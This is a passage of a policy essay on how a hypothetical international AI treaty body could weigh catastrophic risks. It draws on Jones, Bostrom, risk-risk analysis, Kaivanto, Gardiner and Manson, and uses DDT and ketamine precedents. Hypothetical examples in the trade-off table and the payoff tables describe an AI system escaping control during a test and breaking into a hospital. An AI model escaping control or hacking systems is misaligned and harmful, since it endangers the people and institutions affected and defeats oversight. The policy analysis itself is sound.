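In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, society chooses how many years, *T*, to run an advanced AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate *g*, and each year the AI has a risk *δ* of killing everyone. Jones assumes growth of 10% a year, five times the historical American rate.

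The answer depends on the value of a year of life, which he writes as *v* and measures in years of consumption. In the United States a typical estimate is $250,000, or about six times average consumption of $40,000, so *v* starts at 6. Running the AI for another year gains *g* and loses *δ* × *v*. As people get richer they have more to lose, so *v* rises, and they should stop when:

*v* = *g*/*δ*

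With a yearly risk of 1%, they should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and *v* rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. This takes 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction during that time.

If *γ* is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much people consume. They should then stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If *γ* is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2% chance. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, even when *γ* is 1, because *g*/*δ* is then 5, which is below *v*, already at 6. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

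In his second model, people can accept a single, immediate risk of extinction in exchange for permanently faster growth. AI also cuts yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| *γ* | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
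|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, but longer lives justify a lot, because extra consumption adds value only up to a ceiling while extra years of life keep adding it. For comparison, the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts put the chance that AI leads to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control at 5%. That estimate is above some of these cutoffs and far below others.

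Jones compares advanced AI with a world without it that grows at 2% a year. A listing would leave most AI legal, so a treaty body needs a different comparison. Suppose that legal AI alone would halve mortality and raise growth to 4%, and that the listed capability would only raise growth further, to 10%. With *γ* at 2, Jones's formula then gives a cutoff of 2.1%, compared with 29% when the medical gains depend on the risky system. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends heavily on whether narrower AI can do the medical research.

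The models also give a possible reason for countries to disagree about a listing. Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from growth and so should accept more risk. When *γ* is 2 and the yearly risk is 2%, the average American should refuse to run the AI at all. Someone with the same preferences but half the consumption should run it until they are 71% richer.

Jones admits that the model omits the possibility of reducing the risk by spending money on safety or by waiting. It also omits the common view that human extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, and including that view would lower the cutoffs. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include safety progress during a pause. A correction in August 2025 reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing was the best choice. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* calls Jones's assumption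 that society can make one collective decision about AI "a big if", and a treaty is an attempt to make such a decision possible.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about extinction, reaches a much more permissive conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by counting only people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing.

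In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

So *x* can be as high as 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life instead, the limit would be 33%.

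Launching now or never is an artificial choice, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *m*₀ be yearly mortality before launch (1/40), *m*₁ mortality after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe if launch happens today, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The delay that gives the most expected years of life is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

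If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these results:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Slow safety progress can make waiting pointless, while fast progress means that a short wait is enough.

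This version of the model greatly exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It assumes a constant mortality of 1/40 a year, so 2.5% of people die in the first year of waiting. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are far from old age. If mortality during the wait is 1% a year, still above the current rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls 10% a year rises from 8 months to nearly 9 years. This example shows why Bostrom advises readers, in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, not to fixate on the specific numbers.

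In the paper's later models, people should be somewhat more cautious if they value extra years less when they already expect many. Giving priority to the worst off favours speed, because the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. A treatment for ageing that did not need superintelligence would favour a longer wait, since fewer people would die in the meantime.

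Bostrom tentatively favours moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it. Researchers could learn most at that stage because they would have the actual system to study. Entry B would make such study difficult because it has no exemption for safety research. Bostrom also worries that an international ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer at each review.

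In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose loss is a large part of what makes extinction so bad. He also argues that most people would refuse a gamble on these terms, and that nobody should take it for them unless a solid majority of humanity consents. A defender of Bostrom could reply that governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, though this doesn't show that governments are right.

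Maximising average life expectancy would also favour choices that few people would accept. A technology that was certain to kill 96% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 56, so it would pass Bostrom's simplest test. The test shows how large the benefits of success might be, but it is a poor guide to what anyone should be allowed to risk. Bostrom says his analysis does not imply any particular policy.

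### Ketamine and access to medicines

Treaties can also threaten existing benefits. Ketamine is an anaesthetic that usually has little effect on breathing, so health workers can use it for surgery in hospitals with no anaesthetist, oxygen supply or reliable electricity. The World Health Organization (WHO) counts it as an essential medicine. Some people take it recreationally, and heavy use can damage the bladder.

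In 2014 China, which had a serious problem with illegal ketamine, proposed adding it to the strictest schedule of the UN's 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, but later asked for the least strict. WHO's expert committee on drug dependence had reviewed ketamine several times and never recommended international control. Its members concluded that abuse was not a global threat to public health, and feared that control would cut off supply in countries with no affordable alternative. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs postponed its decision in March 2015. The WHO committee repeated its advice that November, and ketamine stayed off the schedules.

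The commission did not list ketamine, so nobody knows whether the committee was right about the harm. The United States has controlled the drug under its own law since 1999, and American hospitals still use it. But the committee was mainly worried about poorer countries, and morphine's history suggests it had good reason. The UN's 1961 convention on narcotic drugs explicitly allows medical use. Even so, a *Lancet* commission reported in 2017 that low-income countries received only 0.1 of the 298.5 tonnes of morphine and equivalent opioids distributed worldwide each year. Poverty and a lack of trained staff explain part of this, but the *Lancet* commission also blamed excessive restrictions.

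The amended Entry A could fail in the same way if hospitals in poor countries could not reach or afford its approved testing facilities.

### What the DDT exemption achieved

South Africa's experience with DDT shows that a country can need a tool again after giving it up. In 1996 it stopped spraying DDT inside houses and switched to another type of insecticide. Mosquitoes resistant to the new insecticide returned, and malaria cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. South Africa then went back to DDT. In KwaZulu-Natal, the province with the most cases, the number fell by more than three-quarters within a year. The province introduced a better malaria drug at about the same time, so DDT was not the only cause of the drop.

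Negotiators finished the text of the Stockholm Convention in Johannesburg in December 2000, soon after this epidemic. They agreed on an exemption that lets countries spray DDT against disease-carrying insects if they follow WHO's guidelines and have no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. These countries must report every three years how much DDT they use, and the parties regularly review whether anyone still needs it.

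Because of the exemption, the listing did not take DDT away from countries that depended on it. Global use of DDT fell by about 30% between 2001 and 2014, with India by far the largest user. Malaria deaths fell by about a third between 2000 and 2015, but mostly for reasons other than DDT. A 2015 study in *Nature* attributed 68% of the malaria cases prevented in Africa since 2000 to insecticide-treated bed nets and only about a tenth to indoor spraying, much of which used other insecticides. DDT was most valuable as a fallback in places where the alternatives failed.

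An AI treaty could copy the register, the reports and the regular reviews. For Entry B, it might let registered projects run undirected AI research if the research aimed to make AI safer and people could not do it by directing the systems themselves. This exemption would be harder to police than the one for DDT, where inspectors can compare the amount a country imports with the number of houses it sprays, although some DDT still ends up on farms. Research that makes AI follow instructions more reliably could also make it more capable, so a project could easily describe capability research as safety research.

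## Can a treaty body weigh the risks on both sides?

Entry A would take a tool away from defenders, push some work beyond the treaty's reach and delay some benefits. The listing is a mistake only if these losses are larger than the harm it prevents. A natural reply to the paralysis objection is therefore to compare the two and choose the smaller risk. This method, called risk-risk analysis, can give an answer where the strong form of precaution forbids every option. But for AI, nobody knows some of the numbers needed to make the comparison.

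### How risk-risk analysis works

Graham and Wiener developed the method in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) through case studies in medicine and environmental law. An official first estimates how much a measure would reduce the target risk. The official then looks for countervailing risks, including those that fall on people outside the official's usual responsibility, and compares them with the reduction. If the countervailing risks outweigh the reduction, or nearly do, the official looks for another measure that would reduce both kinds of risk.

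Esty's 1996 review, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, summarises two of the book's cases. Fish can contain chemicals that cause cancer, but this risk is usually tiny compared with the heart disease that people avoid by eating fish instead of fattier food. Putting less chlorine in drinking water would reduce the risk of cancer, but the extra water-borne disease would probably outweigh the gain.

Risk-risk analysis has also dealt with Sunstein's example of ground-level ozone. In 1999 an American appeals court ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to consider the protection that ozone gives against ultraviolet light as well as the harm it does. Rascoff and Revesz report in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* that the agency studied skin cancer and cataracts and concluded in 2001 that the lost protection was negligible next to the benefits of its stricter limit. Two critics replied that the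 agency had given the ultraviolet evidence too little weight, but by then the dispute was about the size of an effect, which researchers can study.

Sometimes a better design makes the choice easier. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, uses car airbags as an example. By the US government's count in 1997, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives but killed 32 children. A weaker airbag would kill fewer children but save fewer adults, while a smarter one, which Wiener calls a "risk-superior" option, could do better on both. The version of Entry A that lets approved facilities test software for defenders is meant to be the same kind of option.

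Wiener also argues that officials should stop looking for side effects when the burden of searching further would outweigh the harm from the mistakes it would prevent. This matters for AI because a capability could spread before a long study is finished.

### Four types of trade-off

Graham and Wiener classify countervailing risks by whether they involve the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people. In the examples below, the target risk is AI break-ins at hospitals in countries that have joined the treaty.

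| Type | Kind of harm | People affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | A hospital's security team loses its AI system and misses a flaw, which a criminal then uses. |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | The hospital takes its records offline because it can no longer test them properly, and its patients suffer more medication errors. |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | A security company moves its AI systems to a country outside the treaty, where one escapes during a test and breaks into a local hospital. |
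| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Clinics in Kenya cannot use a newer medical assistant because the model can also hack, and their patients receive more wrong diagnoses. |

A risk offset is the easiest to weigh because the body can subtract the break-ins a listing causes from those it prevents. For a risk substitution, the body has to decide how many medication errors are as bad as one break-in. When a listing harms different people from those it protects, the body also has to consider fairness. A listing that prevented 100 deaths in Europe and caused 90 in Kenya would save ten lives overall, but Kenyans would have good reason to object.

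Risk transfers can be hard to see from the country that makes the rule. When the United States stopped logging in large parts of the Pacific Northwest to protect the spotted owl, buyers imported wood pulp from less sustainable sources, such as Siberia and eucalyptus plantations in Brazil. *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (2017) takes this example from Graham and Wiener.

Graham and Wiener think regulators often overlook a risk because the people who bear it have no say, which they call the "omitted voice" problem. An AI treaty could easily have this problem, since non-members would have no vote. Their main remedy is to tell officials to treat the "whole patient", which Esty found too abstract to be useful. He preferred US Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer's proposal for a small central group of experts with authority across government agencies. A treaty committee could play this role, but only if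 its instructions required it to count harm in countries that had not joined.

### Entry A in numbers

A simple calculation shows what the treaty body would need to know. Let *p* be the probability of serious harm if the capability stays unlisted, and *L* the size of that harm. Let *d* be the share of the expected harm that remains after listing because of displacement, and *C* the cost of listing, including flaws that defenders miss and benefits that arrive late. The body should list the capability if:

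*p* × *L* × (1 − *d*) > *C*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 0.05, *L* is 100 units and *C* is 2 units. A unit could be a thousand deaths or anything else the body agrees to count. Without a listing, the expected harm is 5 units.

| Share of harm that remains (*d*) | Expected harm prevented | Cost of listing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | List |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 | List |
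| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 2 | Do not list |
| 1.2 | −1 | 2 | Do not list |

In the last row, the work that moves becomes so much more dangerous that the listing increases the target risk. No reduction in *C* could justify such a listing unless the listing had other benefits.

Two governments can therefore agree about how dangerous AI hacking is and still vote differently if one expects 40% of the harm to occur despite a ban and the other expects 70%. They could narrow the gap between their estimates by studying how quickly people publish comparable models, or reduce *d* by bringing more countries into the treaty. They could also reduce *C* by exempting defenders.

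The body has to avoid counting the same harm twice. If a criminal switches to a downloaded model and breaks into a bank, the loss belongs in *d*. If the bank's security team misses a flaw because it has lost its AI system, the loss belongs in *C*. One break-in can involve both, and then the body has to split the loss between *d* and *C* or count it in only one.

### Kaivanto's model: ban, permit or wait

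In the calculation for Entry A, the body has to decide at once. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), Kim Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, adds the option of waiting while regulators monitor the technology. Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a method for making decisions from unreliable evidence.

In this model, the evidence about a technology gives it a score. Harmful technologies tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. A regulator chooses a cutoff and bans any technology that scores above it. A low cutoff leads to more mistaken listings, and a high one to more missed listings. The best cutoff depends on this ratio:

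*R* = (probability of harmless × extra cost of a mistaken listing) / (probability of harmful × extra cost of a missed listing)

If *R* is very small, the best cutoff is so low that almost any score would lead to a ban, so the regulator should ban the technology now instead of waiting for the score. If *R* is very large, the regulator should permit the technology now. Between these extremes, the evidence could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

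How extreme *R* must be depends on how well the evidence separates harmful technologies from harmless ones. Kaivanto measures this by the gap between their average scores, in standard deviations. With the tolerance used in his illustrations and a gap of 1, an immediate ban is justified only if the expected loss from a missed listing is at least 23 times that from a mistaken one. The required ratio is about 1,500 for a gap of 2 and about 4 for a gap of 0.5. If the evidence can't separate the technologies at all, even a slight difference in expected loss is enough to justify an immediate decision. Weak evidence can therefore be a reason to decide sooner, because the regulator would learn little by waiting.

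The invented numbers for Entry A fit this model. Suppose *d* is 0.4. If the capability is harmful, a missed listing leads to a loss of 100 units, compared with 42 under a listing (40 units of remaining harm plus 2 from the listing itself), so the extra loss is 58. If the capability is harmless, a mistaken listing leads to a loss of 2. *R* is therefore (0.95 × 2)/(0.05 × 58), or about 0.66. When *d* is 0.7, *R* is about 1.36. With a gap of 1, both values are well inside the range for waiting. The simple calculation gives a firm yes or no only because it assumes that no further evidence is coming.

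But Kaivanto's basic model covers a single decision, so it leaves out what might happen during the wait. For example, a developer might publish an AI model's weights while the treaty body is still monitoring that model.

The model counts countervailing risks among the downsides of a ban. Kaivanto's example is the phase-out of ozone-damaging CFCs. Some substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, and some were much more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Such downsides always weaken the case for an immediate ban but defeat it only if they are large enough. Kaivanto confines his argument to the weak form of precaution because people who hold the strongest versions refuse to weigh one error against the other. He thinks Castro and McLaughlin's report on AI makes the same mistake in the opposite direction, by treating lost innovation as a harm that nothing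 can outweigh.

Kaivanto doubts that regulators could use his model for general-purpose AI. For a specific product, they can run a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial with limits on its length and scale, and learn how much loss each error would cause. General-purpose AI has too many possible uses for this. Careless users may misuse it by accident, criminals may misuse it on purpose or take over other people's accounts, and someone may combine it with other tools in a way nobody foresaw. He concludes that regulators cannot identify all the relevant losses. He also expects rival interest groups to dispute the values that go into his model. His university lists the working paper as not refereed, but his doubt about general-purpose AI does not depend on the technical parts of his argument.

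Entry A is somewhat easier to assess because it names one capability. Investigators can study break-ins and estimate the harm they cause. The loss from listing is much harder to estimate, because the entry bans the whole model, including all its uses other than hacking. If the treaty allowed developers to remove the hacking ability and keep the rest, *C* would be smaller and easier to estimate. For Entry B, neither the possible harm nor the loss from listing has clear limits, because faster AI research could affect every field that uses AI.

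### Does the analysis leave out side benefits?

Rascoff and Revesz, two American legal scholars, argued in 2002 that risk-risk analysis was biased against regulation because it covered a rule's unintended harms but left out its unintended benefits. For example, when the United States tightened limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, the air became cleaner, and fewer people died of carbon monoxide poisoning from cars. Policies that reduce greenhouse gases usually reduce ordinary air pollution too.

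Entry A might have similar benefits. Developers would have to test every new model for hacking, and those tests might reveal other dangerous behaviour. Fewer AI break-ins could also mean fewer thefts of other models' weights. Suppose these benefits are worth 0.6 units. When *d* is 0.7, they raise the listing's total benefit from 1.5 to 2.1 units, which is more than its cost of 2, so an analyst who left them out would recommend the wrong vote.

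Rascoff and Revesz also blame the way governments review rules. In 1992 the White House budget office held up a proposed rule on more than 600 workplace air pollutants, arguing that the cost would lower workers' incomes and therefore harm their health. It backed down under pressure from Congress. Congressional investigators found that the office had used the argument to get around a legal ban on cost-benefit analysis and had applied the method incorrectly. Opponents of an AI listing could cite side effects in the same way. A company that would lose a product has good reason to pay for a study of the lost benefits, while few people have a comparable reason to study the benefits of the ban.

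A treaty body would be unwise to rely on officials who want a rule to advertise its side benefits without being told to, because the governments that want a listing may not be the ones that write the analysis. Graham and Wiener defended their approach by appealing to political incentives of this kind, but Rascoff and Revesz rejected the defence.

Wiener had already denied that looking for side harms was anti-regulatory. In 1998 he wrote that three decades of American risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm. In his search for risk-superior options, he also gave credit to measures that reduce several risks at once. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (2020), he recommended studying multiple risks and multiple effects together. Rascoff and Revesz are right that the four types of trade-off include only harms, but they wanted regulators to add side benefits to the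 analysis, not abandon it. A treaty could require the body to count both side harms and side benefits.

### What if nobody knows *p* or *L*?

The treaty body can sometimes decide without a precise probability, by calculating the probability at which a listing breaks even and judging whether the true figure is likely to be higher. With *L* at 100, *C* at 2 and *d* at 0.4, the break-even point is 3.3%. If experts' estimates run from 5% to 20%, all of them support listing, even though the highest is four times the lowest.

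If their estimates run from 1% to 10%, the break-even point falls inside the range and the plain version of Entry A remains in dispute. The body can then look for a measure that does well across the whole range. Suppose the exemption for approved facilities cuts *C* from 2 to 0.5, but accidents and thefts at the facilities raise the remaining share of harm from 0.4 to 0.45. The table shows the expected benefit of each version minus its cost.

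| Probability of serious harm | Entry A without exemption | Entry A with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −1.94 | −0.45 |
| 1% | −1.40 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 4.00 | 5.00 |

At any probability between 1% and 10%, the version with an exemption is better than both the plain version and no listing. Experts who disagreed about the danger could therefore agree on the treaty's wording, although an expert who put the probability at 0.1% would still vote against both versions. Experts would also need reasonable estimates of *C* and *d*, and these are scarce too, since nobody appears to have measured what defenders lost during the shutdown of June 2026.

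This approach is much less useful for Entry B, where estimates of *p* might differ by a factor of a thousand and estimates of *L* by even more. The harm from listing is also very uncertain, because undirected AI research might lead to cures that save millions of lives. A government could get almost any answer by choosing numbers within these ranges. Some people would drop probabilities in such cases and use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

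When the body cannot do the calculation, it needs a default. *Rules for Robots*, by James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, recommends judging AI rules case by case on evidence, and giving priority to existential risks once somebody has shown that the danger is big enough. If nobody can show how big the danger is, this approach leaves the capability unlisted, so it is not neutral. The weak form of precaution, by contrast, does not accept uncertainty as a reason for delay. A treaty that promised only to "weigh all risks" would leave governments to argue over who had the burden of proof whenever the evidence was inconclusive.

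### The two-stage review in the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention deals with part of this problem by having an expert committee assess how dangerous a chemical is before considering what it would cost to control. The screening criteria are purely technical. For example, a chemical counts as persistent if more than half of it remains in water after two months. In the risk profile, the committee then decides, without considering the cost of control, whether the chemical's spread is likely to cause significant harm "such that global action is warranted".

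If the answer is yes, the committee collects information on possible controls. The convention directs it to consider how well they would work, what the alternatives are and what they cost, and any "positive and/or negative impacts on society". This wording covers the side benefits that Rascoff and Revesz found missing elsewhere.

PFOS, a chemical once common in stain repellents and firefighting foam, went through both stages. Sweden proposed it in 2005, and the committee adopted a risk profile the following year. When the committee turned to controls, it had to consider uses with no ready substitute, such as hydraulic fluid for aircraft. In 2009 the parties restricted PFOS but allowed several of these uses to continue, much as they had for DDT.

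If an AI treaty copied this order, the main gain would be that nobody could dispute the danger by pointing to the harm a ban would do. One panel would study the July break-in and the results of hacking tests. Another would study what defenders would lose under a ban and how much work would move elsewhere. If the second panel found that a full ban would do too much harm, the first panel's finding on the danger would still stand, and the parties could choose an exemption or a lighter control.

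Kaivanto's model also shows a weakness in this order. The amount of evidence of danger needed depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, but the first panel would have to decide without considering that harm. The Stockholm committee can rely partly on fixed criteria because a molecule breaks down at much the same rate whoever owns it. The danger of an AI hacking system depends on how quickly people repair their software and on what attackers already have, so a criterion that made sense one year could be badly out of date the next.

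Studying one danger in isolation can also make a ban look safer than it is. Opponents of nuclear power once invoked precaution because of accidents and waste, but OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* asks whether avoiding nuclear power is still the precautionary choice now that climate change is a serious threat. Similarly, a panel that looked only at AI attacks might call for global action before anyone had asked how many attacks the same systems prevent. The second panel could correct this, but by then governments might find it awkward to do nothing.

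Delay would be the biggest drawback. PFOS took four years from proposal to listing, and other chemicals have taken much longer. The European Union proposed listing short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, in 2006. The committee did not adopt a risk profile until 2015, and the parties listed them in 2017. Downloadable AI models trail the best closed models by months, so a similar review of Entry A would probably end long after anyone could download a system it covers.

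An AI treaty could keep the two questions separate but have both panels work at the same time, with a deadline of a few months. It could also apply Steel's consistency requirement by holding both panels to the same standard of evidence. The second panel would waste some work whenever the first found no serious danger, but that would be a small loss compared with a year's delay. Both panels would need test results and usage records that only AI companies have. The treaty would have to give the panels the right to demand this evidence, even when it weakens the company's case.

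## Does limiting precaution to catastrophes answer the objection?

Weighing the risks on both sides works least well for Entry B, because the danger is hard to estimate. Another reply to the paralysis objection is to apply precaution only to catastrophes. A listing that raised software prices or put a few companies out of business would then not break the rule used to justify it, since neither harm is a catastrophe.

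The narrower rule still fails if it keeps the wording of the strong form. In 1994 the first European "Seas at Risk" conference declared that if the worst case for an activity is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about its safety is sufficient to stop it. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, gives this as an example of the strong form. People can imagine a terrible worst case for a treaty too, and nobody can remove every small doubt about its safety. Sunstein and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner have both proposed more careful versions.

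### Sunstein's principle for catastrophes

Sunstein also defends a precautionary principle of his own in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007). He argues that governments should take precautions against even unlikely worst cases when the harm would be great enough. One reason is that people sometimes fail to see how much a small chance of an enormous loss matters. Another is that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits decades later.

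How much precaution the principle justifies depends on what regulators know. If they can estimate a probability, they first multiply it by the harm. A yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80,000 deaths a year on average, which could justify a large expense even though the disaster will almost certainly not happen in any given year. Regulators may then add a margin of safety, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average loss from fire. If they have no probabilities at all, Sunstein thinks maximin can be reasonable, provided they do not give up too much to avoid the worst case.

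None of this contradicts Sunstein's objection, because he asks regulators to compare options instead of forbidding every option that carries a risk. A critic who cites him against all precaution on AI extinction therefore leaves out a large part of his view. But he also wants regulators to count the dangers that a precaution creates, so his principle does not automatically favour a listing.

### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

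Maximin often leads to absurd choices. Clarke retells a 1975 example from the economist John Harsanyi. You live in New York and have two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York. The other is interesting and well paid, but it is in Chicago and you would have to fly there the next day. Since the plane might crash, the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death, so under maximin you would have to take the dull job, however safe flying is.

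Harsanyi was criticising John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. But Rawls never recommended it for everyday choices, and he gave conditions under which it makes sense. Gardiner took over these conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006):

1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, or have good reason to discount the ones they have.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
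3. The options they reject could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept.

Gardiner added another condition, that the threats must be realistic. Harsanyi's traveller could look up how often planes crash and cares a lot about getting a better job, so the first two conditions fail and Gardiner would not use maximin.

Climate change is Gardiner's main example of a case that does meet the conditions. In the journal *Ethics*, Gardiner (2004) argued that some of its possible effects are catastrophic and that nobody knows how likely abrupt climate change is. On the second condition, he cited the widespread view that stabilising emissions would cost "only" 2% of world production. People might reasonably care little about losing 2% when the alternative could be a catastrophe.

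Entry B clearly meets the third condition if undirected AI research could end in human extinction. It probably meets the first as well, because there is good reason to discount the probabilities that surveys produce. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate for extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, but it was 10% among other researchers who were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people losing control of AI. A disaster from one cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster from any cause.

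The second condition is much harder to meet. Supporters of Entry B can point out that people could still direct AI systems in research, so the world would get many of the same benefits later. But some opponents share Bostrom's hope that advanced AI will cure ageing, and they care about those gains more than almost anything else.

Clarke found the same problem in the dispute over genetically modified crops. Supporters say the crops could secure the world's food supply. Opponents reply that they won't, or that farmers could secure it without them. Gardiner reads these replies as arguments about whether the second condition holds. Clarke finds this implausible, because the opponents obviously care about feeding people. Gardiner's reading is easier to defend than Clarke allows, since a gain people can get another way is not a reason to take a risk. Entry B's supporters would still have to show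 that there is another way to get the gain.

Entry A fits the conditions badly. Hospitals and banks care a great deal about a tool that finds their software flaws, and most of the break-ins people fear would be terrible but not unacceptable in Rawls's sense. Clarke objects more generally that Gardiner's principle covers far fewer cases than people who appeal to precaution want. Its narrow scope could be an advantage for a treaty body, since a rule reserved for a few extreme cases is harder to abuse. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that Gardiner has found the core of the idea, arguing that a handful of precautionary practices in navigation match people's intuitions better than his single rule.

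### Entry B as a table

The figures below are invented. Zero is the value of a world in which undirected AI research goes ahead safely. Listing Entry B reduces that value by 10 units through lost progress, and a catastrophe reduces it by 1,000.

| | AI stays under control | AI escapes control | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not list | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| List | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Under maximin, listing is the better choice because its worst outcome is −10, compared with −1,000 for not listing. The body does not need to know how likely AI is to escape control. It also gives up little, since it could gain at most 10 units by not listing.

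Suppose now that a severe pandemic might arrive, and that only the products of undirected AI research could stop it.

| | AI stays under control, no pandemic | AI escapes control | Pandemic that only this research could stop | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not list | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| List | −10 | −10 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

The worst outcomes are now equal, so maximin no longer favors either option. Clarke accepts that Gardiner's principle avoids the paradox in the strong form because it compares options, but comparing them helps only if their worst outcomes differ. Gardiner's second condition concerns whether people care about gains above a guaranteed minimum they can live with, and listing no longer gives the body that minimum.

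A tie under maximin permits both options, while the strong form forbids both, so neither helps a body that has to vote. If its treaty says that no party may risk a catastrophe, the body is completely paralyzed, because every available vote risks one. Limiting precaution to catastrophes removes lost profits and delayed software from the argument, but a critic can rebuild the objection with a single catastrophe that precaution itself might cause.

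Small changes to the rule or the table break the tie, but not for good reasons. One refinement of maximin compares the second-worst outcomes when the worst are equal. These are 0 without a listing and −10 with it, so the body should not list, and 10 units of ordinary cost decide a choice between two catastrophes. If the ordinary cost of listing were added to the pandemic, the worst outcome of listing would be −1,010, and maximin would rule out listing. But 10 units are only 1% of the catastrophe, and nobody can measure a catastrophe that precisely. Clarke mentions the deeper difficulty that people may have no rational way to rank some disasters, such as extreme famine and extreme global warming.

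A supporter of listing might object that a pandemic would leave survivors and so is less bad than extinction. Scoring the pandemic at −500 instead of −1,000 makes listing the maximin choice again. But an opponent can then describe an engineered virus that kills everyone. As long as a disaster only has to be possible to go in the table, each side can always add another.

### Manson's comparison with Pascal's wager

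The philosopher Neil Manson made this criticism in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). Turner and Hartzell explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) that he divides every version of the principle into a possible harm, a required level of knowledge and a remedy. In the version he calls the "catastrophe principle", the harm is catastrophic and we need to know only that it might happen.

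Manson compares this with an argument by the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. Believers gain eternal happiness if God exists and lose little if he does not. Pascal concluded that people should try to believe, even if they think God's existence unlikely. A well-known objection is that there might be a different god. Turner and Hartzell imagine one who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe just to be safe. Pascal's reasoning would then support both belief and disbelief.

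Limiting precaution to catastrophes does not answer the objection if any possible catastrophe counts. Manson's example is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to limit greenhouse gases. Deep cuts in emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression that brings militarist governments to power, and those governments could start a nuclear war. The catastrophe principle therefore forbids both cutting emissions and not cutting them.

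Unlike a treaty, Pascal's argument involves infinite stakes. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a workshop draft, points out that infinite stakes make probabilities useless, because any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinity. Human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so an option ten times as likely to cause it is ten times as bad in that respect. The body can therefore use likelihood to break the tie, but it first needs to know which catastrophes a listing might cause.

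### Could a listing lead to a pandemic or a war?

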